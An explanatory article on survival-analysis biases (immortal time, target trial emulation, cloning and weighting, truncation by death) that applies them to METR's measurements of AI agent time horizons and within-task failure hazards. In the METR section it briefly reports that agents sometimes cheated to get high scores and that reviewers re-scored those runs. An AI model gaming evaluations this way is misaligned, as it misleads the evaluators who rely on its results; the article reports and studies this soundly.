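The choice of time zero can reverse a study's conclusion. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a large observational study suggested that hormone therapy protects women from coronary heart disease, while a later randomised trial found that it raises the risk. The observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, so it tended to miss women the therapy had harmed early on. When other researchers used the same data to compare women who were just starting hormones with women who weren't starting them, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's. In a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the hazard ratio was 0.56 when the analysis included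 immortal time and 1.12 when the researchers imitated a trial. Hansford and colleagues also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

Emulating a target trial does not by itself remove confounding. If doctors gave aspirin to healthier patients and the records don't show who was healthier, a perfectly aligned study will still overstate aspirin's benefit. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, argues that other kinds of observational study are sometimes more valid. Writing down the protocol still shows which trial the data can imitate. For instance, if nearly everyone in the records already takes aspirin, the feasible trial is one that tests stopping it.

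### Time-dependent exposure

The simplest correction is a regression version of the Mantel-Byar method. It models the hazard of death at time t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β·A(t) + γ·Z)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of an untreated reference patient, A(t) is 0 until the patient starts treatment and 1 from then on, and Z stands for recorded characteristics such as age. The treatment's hazard ratio is exp(β).

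The main assumption, adapted from Mantel-Byar, is that among patients with the same Z, new recipients would otherwise have had the same prospects as those still waiting.

Even when that holds, the model can fail if the effect changes over time. A stem cell transplant, for example, sharply raises the risk of death at first and may lower it later. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (Xu and Mansmann, 2026) shows that exp(β) is then a kind of average over the follow-up of the ratio of the death rate after transplant to the rate before it. A patient deciding whether to have a transplant needs to know both the early effect and the later one.

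The hazard ratio also does not convert directly into a chance of survival. Setting A(t) to 1 for everyone from the start would assume transplants for patients who died or relapsed while waiting, and the data contain no information about how those patients would have fared with a transplant.

### Nested trials and the bladder cancer study

A patient may be eligible for a target trial many times. A woman who could have started hormone therapy in any of 120 months has 120 possible time zeros. The analyst can pick one of them or use them all, which gives a sequence of nested trials:

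1. For each month, list everyone who is eligible and has not yet started treatment.
2. Put those who start in that month in the treated group and the rest in the comparison group.
3. Follow both groups from that month. If someone in the comparison group starts treatment later, censor them in this trial on that day. They will appear as treated in a later trial.
4. Pool the trials, adjusting for patients' characteristics at each time zero and weighting for the censoring in step 3.

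The main assumption is that starters and non-starters in the same month are comparable, given their records up to then. Because the same person appears in many trials, the analyst has to widen the confidence intervals. If only a few patients start in a given month, that month's trial provides very little information about the treatment.

Pichler, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events*, used nested trials to test the popular idea that side effects from checkpoint inhibitors are a sign that these cancer drugs are working. The drugs help the immune system attack tumours, and they sometimes make it attack healthy tissue too. Several studies had found that patients with these side effects live longer. But the side effects take time to appear. Among the 335 patients with advanced bladder cancer in this study, 122 had one,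 after a median of three months.

The study compared the usual analysis with two corrected ones. One of these used 191 nested trials, with a new trial starting every week, and counted patients as exposed if they had a side effect within a month.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio for death | Hazard ratio for death or progression |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect at any time, counted from the start | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.65) | 0.37 (0.25 to 0.56) |
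| Time-dependent exposure | 1.10 (0.69 to 1.75) | 0.88 (0.59 to 1.30) |
| Nested trials | 0.90 (0.62 to 1.30) | 1.02 (0.72 to 1.44) |

An apparent 59% reduction in the hazard of death disappeared under both corrections, though the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The one-month window also seems to leave up to a month of immortal time in each trial, since patients count as exposed only if they live until the side effect. That bias would favour the patients with side effects, so it can't explain why the benefit disappeared. A more serious problem is that nobody could run the target trial, because doctors can't assign a side effect. The result is best read as evidence that the earlier association came from timing.

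Nested trials automatically give every comparison patient a time zero, but they can't do so when the comparison group comes from a separate database with no date on which treatment might have started. One remedy, time-distribution matching, gives each comparison patient a random start date drawn from the treated patients' dates and drops anyone who had died by then. Weymann and colleagues report that in recent simulations this removed only part of the bias, perhaps because it ignores patient characteristics that affect when treatment starts. They propose using those characteristics to estimate several plausible dates for each patient, then combining the results. In their study of genome sequencing for advanced cancer, the two methods gave similar survival estimates, but theirs had larger standard errors, which reflect the uncertainty about the missing dates.

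### Cloning, censoring and weighting

Some treatment strategies cannot be told apart on the first day. If a study compares "surgery within three months of diagnosis" with "no surgery", a patient who dies in the second month without an operation has followed both strategies. Cloning handles this by putting a copy of the patient in each group.

In a hypothetical group of 200 people with lung cancer, 100 are fit and 100 are frail. In the first three months, 10 of the fit and 40 of the frail die. At three months, surgeons operate on 60 of the 90 remaining fit patients and 20 of the 60 remaining frail ones. Over the rest of the year, a fifth of the remaining fit patients and half of the remaining frail ones die, with or without surgery, so the operation does not affect survival. At one year, 102 of the original 200 patients (51%) are alive.

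The analysis goes as follows:

1. Make two copies of every patient at diagnosis and assign one copy to each strategy.
2. Follow both copies. The 50 early deaths count in both groups, so neither group has immortal time.
3. Censor a copy when the patient's treatment stops matching its strategy. At three months, this removes 70 patients without an operation from the surgery group and 80 with one from the other group.
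4. Give the remaining copies more weight, to stand in for similar patients who were censored.

| Analysis | Alive at one year, surgery | Alive at one year, no surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients grouped by what happened later | 73% | 37% |
| Cloned and censored, without weights | 54% | 47% |
| Cloned, censored and weighted | 51% | 51% |

Cloning removes most of the false benefit. A gap of seven percentage points remains because the censoring is informative, removing mostly frail patients from the surgery group and mostly fit patients from the other group.

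Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights correct for this. The weight of a patient who is still under observation at time t is

W(t) = 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

where pₖ is the probability of staying uncensored at step k, given that the patient was still under observation just before it and given everything relevant recorded up to then. In the surgery group, a fit patient had a 60/90 chance of staying and gets a weight of 1.5. A frail patient had a 20/60 chance and gets a weight of 3. The 60 fit patients now count as 90 and the 20 frail ones as 60, which restores the mix of patients alive at three months. The analyst then calculates survival as usual, replacing the numbers of deaths and of patients at risk with sums of weights.

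The formula works for any censoring that depends on recorded facts, whether the analyst created it or patients dropped out. It would also apply to agent runs that an operator kills, provided the log contains whatever the operator reacted to. To keep the weights from becoming very large, many analysts put a second probability in the numerator, calculated from baseline characteristics alone.

The weights depend on three assumptions. First, the records must contain everything that influences both censoring and the outcome. If nobody had recorded fitness in the example, every patient in a group would get the same weight, and the estimates would stay at 54% and 47%. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of remaining uncensored. If surgeons never operated on frail patients, no weight could make the surgery group represent them. If they operated on only one of the 60 frail patients,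 that patient would count as 60 people and largely determine the result. Third, the model for the probability of remaining uncensored must be correct, which is harder when that probability depends on a long history.

A time-dependent analysis of the same 200 patients would also need the fitness records. After three months, 28% of the operated patients and 37% of the others die, but this gap disappears when the analyst compares patients of the same fitness. Weighting has an advantage over ordinary regression when fitness changes during the study and treatment affects it. In that case, a regression that adjusts for current fitness removes part of the treatment's effect, and one that doesn't adjust is confounded.

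Cloning estimates the effect of following a treatment strategy. It can't estimate the effect of being assigned to a treatment regardless of what happens next, which is what many trials report, because both groups contain the same people at the start.

Martinuka and colleagues compared these methods on the records of 478 Covid-19 patients at a Spanish hospital, some of whom received a treatment they call "X". Counting treated patients as exposed from admission gave a hazard ratio for death in hospital of 0.66. Time-dependent exposure gave 0.79, or 0.76 after adjusting for differences between patients. Cloning with a two-day window for starting treatment gave 0.68, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.02. This is close to the biased estimate of 0.66, but it measures the effect of starting treatment in the first two days rather than at any time.

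None of these corrections accounts for competing events unless the analyst adds a method for them. In the same hospital, the standard survival method censored patients who had gone home or moved elsewhere, and estimated the risk of dying in the hospital at 55%. Treating both kinds of discharge as competing events lowered the estimate to 38%.

### Truncation by death

The outcomes so far have been death or something close to it, but researchers sometimes want to measure something that only living patients have, such as quality of life a year after treatment. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of knee replacement that included only patients who reported on their function after 12 months. The patients who didn't reply still had some level of knee function, and weighting can help account for their missing answers. But a patient who has died has no quality of life to estimate, a problem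 statisticians call truncation by death.

Suppose a treatment is given to one group of 100 patients and withheld from a similar group. Each group contains three types of patient.

| Type of patient | Number | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 60 | Alive, score 70 | Alive, score 70 |
| Survives only with treatment | 20 | Alive, score 40 | Dead |
| Dies either way | 20 | Dead | Dead |

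The average quality-of-life score is 62.5 among treated survivors and 70 among untreated survivors. The treatment has saved 20 lives and made nobody's life worse, but it seems to lower quality of life by 7.5 points. Weighting the survivors to represent the dead would not fix this, because it would estimate the scores in an imaginary world where nobody dies.

The survivor average causal effect compares scores only among patients who would survive either way. If S(1) and S(0) record whether a patient would be alive with and without treatment, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the scores, it is

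E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = alive]

It is zero in the table, which is correct for those 60 patients. But nobody can identify them, because a treated patient who is alive might have died without treatment, and the data never show both outcomes for one person.

The data limit the effect to a range if the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Then all 60 untreated survivors belong to the group that survives either way, and so do 60 of the 80 treated survivors. If those 60 treated survivors are the ones with the highest scores, their average is 70 and the effect is zero. If they are the ones with the lowest scores, their average is 60 and the effect is −10. The data can't narrow this range without more assumptions, and the range may be wrong if the treatment does kill some patients who would otherwise have lived.

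Hazard ratios have a related weakness, because each day's hazard describes only the people who have survived until then. Xu and Mansmann discuss a proposal to define the hazard ratio at each time among patients who would survive that long under either treatment. This proposal has the same drawback, because we cannot observe which patients belong to that group. They instead recommend comparing the risk of death by a fixed date under strategies chosen at time zero, which keeps everyone in the comparison.

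### Four remedies on leukaemia data

Researchers often treat the corrections as interchangeable. In October 2026 Xu and Mansmann tested four of them on a problem much like the Stanford one. Patients with acute myeloid leukaemia whose first chemotherapy has worked may then receive a donor stem cell transplant, but only if they don't relapse or die while waiting. Xu and Mansmann asked how much a transplant planned for a given month changes the risk of dying within three years, compared with chemotherapy alone. Patients who relapse or die before the planned date still count in the transplant strategy.

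One of the methods was the time-dependent Cox model, and another was the landmark supermodel, which combines many landmark analyses, in this case one for each month. A multi-state model estimates a separate hazard for each possible transition between remission, transplant, relapse and death. The g-formula models what happens in each short interval, then simulates patients under each strategy and counts the deaths.

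The simulations used 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 patients each, so the true answer was known. The table gives the average error in the risk ratio for a transplant that is planned at three months and halves the hazard of death. A negative error makes the transplant look more beneficial than it is.

| How the risk of death behaves | Time-dependent Cox | Landmark supermodel | Multi-state | g-formula |
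|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on time since the study began | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.000 | −0.073 |
| Clock restarts at transplant or relapse | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.011 | −0.124 |
| Clock restarts, and early relapse is deadlier | 0.059 | −0.007 | 0.037 | −0.103 |

The Cox model performs well when every patient's risk follows the same time scale. It performs poorly when risk after a transplant depends on the time since surgery, because it compares a patient in the dangerous first week after surgery with one who has been stable for months and assumes that their risks stay in a fixed proportion. Adding more flexible terms for the date of the transplant did not help much. The landmark supermodel underestimates a real benefit, as a single landmark does. Its error in the last row may be small because two errors partly cancel.

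The g-formula did worst, though perhaps more because of the version tested than the method itself. That version assumed a straight-line trend over time, which could not match the simulated hazards, and a more flexible trend might have reduced the error. The multi-state model had the advantage of being set up in advance with the clocks that mattered. Its lead also depended on the shape of the hazard. When the simulation used a different curve for the risk of death, with the clock restarting and early relapse deadlier, the multi-state model had the largest error of the four, at 0.037, compared with 0.010 for the Cox model.

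The same methods were then applied to data from 1,063 real patients in three German-Austrian trials, 323 of whom had a transplant in first remission. For a transplant planned at six months, the Cox, landmark and multi-state methods gave risk ratios between 0.81 and 0.83 when time was measured on one clock for all patients. The g-formula gave 1.00, meaning no benefit. When the clock could restart and the timing of relapse mattered, the Cox model also showed no benefit, with a risk ratio of 1.02, while the landmark method gave 0.84 and the multi-state model 0.89.

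These estimates can't be used to judge what a transplant does, because the analysis adjusted only for age and genetic risk, and doctors surely considered more than that when choosing patients. But their disagreement matters to anyone who runs several methods and is reassured when they agree. Three of the four methods agreed on a benefit only because they all assumed a single clock. That assumption is doubtful, because in the trial records deaths without relapse rose most steeply just after a transplant, whenever it took place.

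## Whether an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began fitting survival curves to AI agents, mostly with data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They wanted to know whether an agent that has got through the first hours of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next hour. If it does, agents should succeed at very long tasks more often than they would if their failure rate stayed constant. But the failure rate across all tasks also falls over time when each task has its own constant rate and those rates differ, because the runs that survive for many hours are mostly on tasks that suit the agent.

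### How METR measures a time horizon

METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or two and the longest about 30 hours. The method has three steps:

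1. Time skilled people on each task, and rate its length by the geometric mean of their times.
2. Run the agent about eight times on each task, and score each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve for the agent's chance of success, S(t), on a task that takes a person time t.

The curve is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.8, the agent succeeds 75% of the time on 30-minute tasks and 25% of the time on eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

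Time on this curve is human working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve also uses only each run's final result, not when the run went wrong. So any claim about what happens "as a task goes on" comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones.

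Kwa and colleagues give the number of runs per task as approximately eight because infrastructure failures spoiled a few. METR now launches six runs per task and restarts them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Reviewers also check whether the agent had enough tokens, and they re-score runs in which it cheated to get a high score. Lost runs are therefore probably a smaller problem here than in benchmarks that set aside a quarter of their trials.

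METR's larger problem is that its tasks are too easy for the best models. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, but METR (2026) noted that even this suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When an agent solves nearly every task, the results barely constrain the upper end of its curve. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

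In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models still do worse than people on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

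### Human times come only from successful attempts

In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. Kwa and colleagues calculated task lengths from the successes alone because they wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and the pay scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up and move on to something easier. Researchers estimated the time for tasks that nobody had completed successfully under the official conditions.

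This is survivorship bias among the people whose completion times set the scale. Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task, and the slowest two give up. The geometric mean of the three recorded times is 2.9 hours, but it would be 5.0 hours with all five. An agent that solves tasks like this half the time then gets a horizon of 2.9 hours instead of 5.0, so the bias makes agents look less capable than they are.

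Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They add that the bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, so the method may also understate how fast models are improving. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the analysis could not test whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

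Random error in the human times has the opposite effect for the strongest models. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest ratings are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of agents that can solve those tasks. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

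The two errors are similar in size, and it isn't clear whether the published horizons of the strongest models are too high or too low. The answer also depends on whose time is used to measure the tasks. In a small comparison on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

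Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed the simplest survival model for METR's results. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its hazard is constant and

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents may be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

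Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord judged that constant-hazard curves fitted six agents about as well overall as METR's curves, with one fewer parameter, and called for a formal comparison.

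People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord's essay gives the constant-hazard predictions as 12.5% and 6.25%, which are too high and understate the contrast. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability, which would make the overall success rate fall more slowly even if each person's hazard were constant.

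In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises with time if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The difference in κ has a large practical effect, as the table shows for three agents with the same 50% horizon of two hours.

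| Shape κ | Success at 12 minutes | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 31% |

A falling hazard makes an agent better at very long tasks than its half-life would suggest, and worse at short ones. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, since the 99% horizon is about 1.7 minutes in the first row and six seconds in the second.

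Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, not by the better fit alone, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. But the agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they attempted largely the same tasks. If differences between those tasks create a false decline for one model, they will probably do so for the others.

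### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

Suppose 1,000 runs start. Half have a constant 20% chance of failing in each hour, and the other half have a constant 1% chance.

| Hour | High-risk runs at the start | Low-risk runs at the start | Failures in the hour | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 105 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 495 | 85 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 485 | 56 | 7.6% |
| 6 | 164 | 475 | 38 | 5.9% |

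The pooled hazard falls by nearly half, though no run has improved. High-risk runs fail early, so their share of the remaining runs drops from half to about a quarter. Statisticians call these unmeasured differences frailty. James Vaupel and colleagues described frailty's effect on human death rates in 1979.

The pooled hazard can fall even while the risk of failure is rising in every run. If the two hourly risks rise in equal steps over the six hours, one from 20% to 25% and the other from 1% to 1.5%, the pooled hazard still falls from 10.5% to 7.0%.

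METR's curve can hide the same effect, but it mixes tasks rather than runs. Two tasks that each take a person six hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. If half the tasks of every length carry a 20% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 1% risk, the success rate on six-hour tasks is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.99⁶, or 60%. An analyst who treats the whole curve as a survival curve would calculate exactly the hazards in the table.

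In METR's data, a model's chance of success differs widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that every run had the same result in 83% of model-task combinations. Zhao reports that the figure would be about 60% if runs of equally long tasks were independent and had the same chance of success.

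Zhao worked out exactly what METR's curve can show about the hazard within tasks. In his model, a task that takes a person time t has a frailty Z, and the agent's chance of solving it is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

The shape k describes the hazard within a single task, while Hamilton's κ describes the curve for all tasks together. Z can have any distribution that is the same at every task length.

Zhao proved that a METR curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β, but not from a smaller k. A slope of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls within tasks (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). A rising hazard is possible at any slope, and a slope above 1 implies one. The same holds for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 are only lower limits on k. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard and differed only in frailty, the fitted κ was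 0.53, lower than any of Hamilton's estimates.

A slope is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes put its slope almost exactly at 1. In Zhao's model, that would rule out a falling hazard and leave a constant or rising one possible, but only if both horizons were exact.

### What repeated runs add

An agent's repeated runs on the same task supply the missing information. If the runs are independent, two of them both succeed with probability

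p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

So succeeding twice on a task of length t is as hard as succeeding once on an equally frail task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds at every level of frailty, and therefore also for the average over tasks:

chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a log₂ time axis, where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k.

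With a constant hazard, two separate one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the shift is exactly one doubling. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long run is more dangerous than a fresh start. Two one-hour runs are then equivalent to a single run of less than two hours, and the shift is smaller. For a curve with slope 0.8, the chances at the 50% horizon are:

| k | Hazard within a task | Two successes are as hard as one on a task | Both runs succeed |
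|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times as long | 36% |
| 2 | Rising | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

More agreement between runs is evidence of a rising hazard. Runs agree more when tasks differ more, and large differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve. If the tasks differ greatly and the curve is still as steep as METR finds, the hazard within each task must be rising.

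GPT-5's results give a rough idea of where agents fall. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, two runs will both succeed on 42% of the tasks. With a slope of 0.8, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6. But the three percentages in the table are close together, so an estimate needs many tasks and is sensitive to anything else that makes runs agree.

Zhao shows that if the average hazard from the start of a task up to each point never increases, the shift must be at least one doubling at every length. A shift of less than one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard, under much weaker assumptions about the hazard's shape than the Weibull form.

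### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to the two sets of runs METR has published. Time Horizon 1.0 has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The two share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The main analysis excludes runs with fatal errors, but including them made little difference.

The estimates rest on several assumptions, and Zhao states that the data verify none of them:

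- Two runs of a task are independent once the task is fixed. An outage that spoils several runs at once would make them agree for the wrong reason, and the hazard would appear to rise.
- Differences in frailty are the same among short tasks and long ones.
- The success curve has the shape that METR uses.
- Evaluators' decisions to rerun or exclude runs are unrelated to the results. In one of Zhao's calculations, tasks enter the analysis more often the likelier the agent is to fail them, and a true 1/k of 1 comes out as 1.14.

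To reduce the effect of shared outages, Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. He identified batches by gaps of at least an hour between start times. The table counts the frontier models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose 95% confidence interval for 1/k is entirely below 1, which indicates a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
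|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

No model in either release had an interval for 1/k entirely above 1, which would have indicated a falling hazard. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a decline, not evidence that there is none. The evidence for a rising hazard is stronger in Time Horizon 1.0. For GPT-5, the estimate of 1/k from different batches is 0.30 in Time Horizon 1.0 (interval 0.12 to 0.54, k about 3.3) and 0.45 in Time Horizon 1.1 (interval 0.23 to 0.82, k about 2.2).

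In Time Horizon 1.0, the original curves for o3 and GPT-5 already have estimated slopes slightly above 1, which is compatible only with a rising hazard. A separate analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, found that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, those figures imply a k of about 1.6, but they come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmation.

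The results for Time Horizon 1.1 depend heavily on where the human times came from. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k is 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with only the tasks that people completed under timed conditions, and 0.98 with only those that have estimated times. Using fewer tasks also widens the intervals, which may partly explain why none of the ten frontier models passes the test in the third row. But the median for all tasks is lower than for either subset. That could happen if mixing the two kinds of task creates some of the apparent rise, because they differ in difficulty and their proportions vary with task length. Zhao considers this possible but has not shown it to be the cause.

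According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's estimate of how long a human would take for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Relying on estimates may matter more in the November 2026 suite, since it is harder to recruit and time people on work that takes a week or more.

Random error in the human times probably does not explain the rising hazard, because it would normally inflate 1/k and push the estimate towards a falling hazard. When Zhao used Barry's estimates to correct for this error, the median 1/k for frontier models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in Time Horizon 1.1, and from 0.39 to 0.34 in Time Horizon 1.0. The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. If the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, no correction is needed.

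Correlation between runs is harder to rule out. Zhao found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agree more than runs in different batches, but his test would usually miss a modest effect. In simulations, it detected an excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. To overturn the results by itself, correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in Time Horizon 1.1 and 0.57 in Time Horizon 1.0. Comparing batches cannot reveal a fault that affects all of them, such as a broken scoring script that fails every run.

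### Dropping tasks that all models or no models solve

Removing tasks that every model or no model solves selects tasks by their outcomes and can distort the estimated hazard. Evaluators may want to remove these tasks because they don't help to rank the models.

Suppose an agent attempts 30 tasks of the same length. It always solves ten of them, never solves another ten, and solves each of the remaining ten half the time. Its success rate is 50%, and two runs on the same task both succeed 42% of the time. The evaluator then drops 20 tasks because other models also always solve the first ten and never solve the second ten. The success rate on the rest is still 50%, but two runs both succeed only 25% of the time. With the slope unchanged at 0.8, the estimated k falls from about 1.6 to 0.5. Removing the tasks on which the agent's runs always agreed makes a rising hazard appear to be a falling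 one, even though the agent has not changed.

Zhao measured this bias in simulations based on METR's tasks. Filtering raised the estimate of 1/k by between 0.15 and 0.32 on average. Without filtering, the average error was at most about 0.02. If the true value of 1/k were 0.8, filtering could make the hazard appear nearly constant or even decreasing. Zhao reports filtered results from METR's data for comparison but does not count them as evidence.

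METR selected some tasks based on human outcomes. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 very short tasks, then removed five because more than one person had failed them. Barry found that leaving out all the short tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so removing the five probably matters little for METR's main results.

### Does the curve have the right shape?

Zhao's evidence for a rising hazard depends on METR's curve accurately describing how success varies with task length, and several analyses cast doubt on that. Barry tested a range of alternatives by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Weibull curves, flexible local curves and most versions of METR's curve performed about equally well. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model performed best. The data are apparently too noisy to support a separate slope for each model, so small differences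 in shape between models' curves should carry little weight.

Barry also found that a few failures on trivial tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon. When he changed the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so occasional failures there flatten it. That raises the estimated success rate on long tasks, which are too few to constrain the curve much.

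When task results are read as survival data, a failure on a one-minute task counts as a high hazard in the first minute. A low background rate of odd failures on easy tasks would therefore help make the hazard appear to fall as a task goes on. METR's software also made the curves slightly too flat, because it penalised steep slopes more than METR intended. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Hamilton fitted his own curves, so that mistake does not explain his result.

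Jonas Moss, in a February 2026 post that Zhao summarises, fitted a model in which tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty for agents. He distinguished success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length. The average curve is flatter because it combines easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. The 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two curves. The average is the relevant curve for a company that will give an agent many different tasks. A company with one well-understood kind of task would learn little from either curve and should test the agent on that task.

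Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve for all 26 models instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did. On this curve, difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rises steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

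It is more plausible that human time is a poor guide to difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes than that the hazard falls almost to zero in that range and then rises again. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, both of which an agent can do almost instantly.

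The flat stretch is a problem for both the claim of a falling hazard and Zhao's evidence of a rising one. Zhao's results largely hold without the shortest tasks. When he kept only tasks of eight minutes or more, nine of the ten frontier models in Time Horizon 1.1 still had intervals below 1. But when he let the curve take any decreasing shape, every interval included 1. The evidence for a rising hazard therefore depends partly on a curve that Nguyen and Fithian have improved on.

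### A rising hazard or harder tasks

Even if k is above 1, agents do not necessarily become more likely to fail as they work. Using k to describe how the failure rate changes within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is like a separate one-hour task. This assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length.

There are reasons to doubt it. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, and does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. Such tasks may be harder for agents from the first minute. If so, k would be above 1 because difficulty grows faster than the time humans need, even if an agent's chance of failing stays constant during a run.

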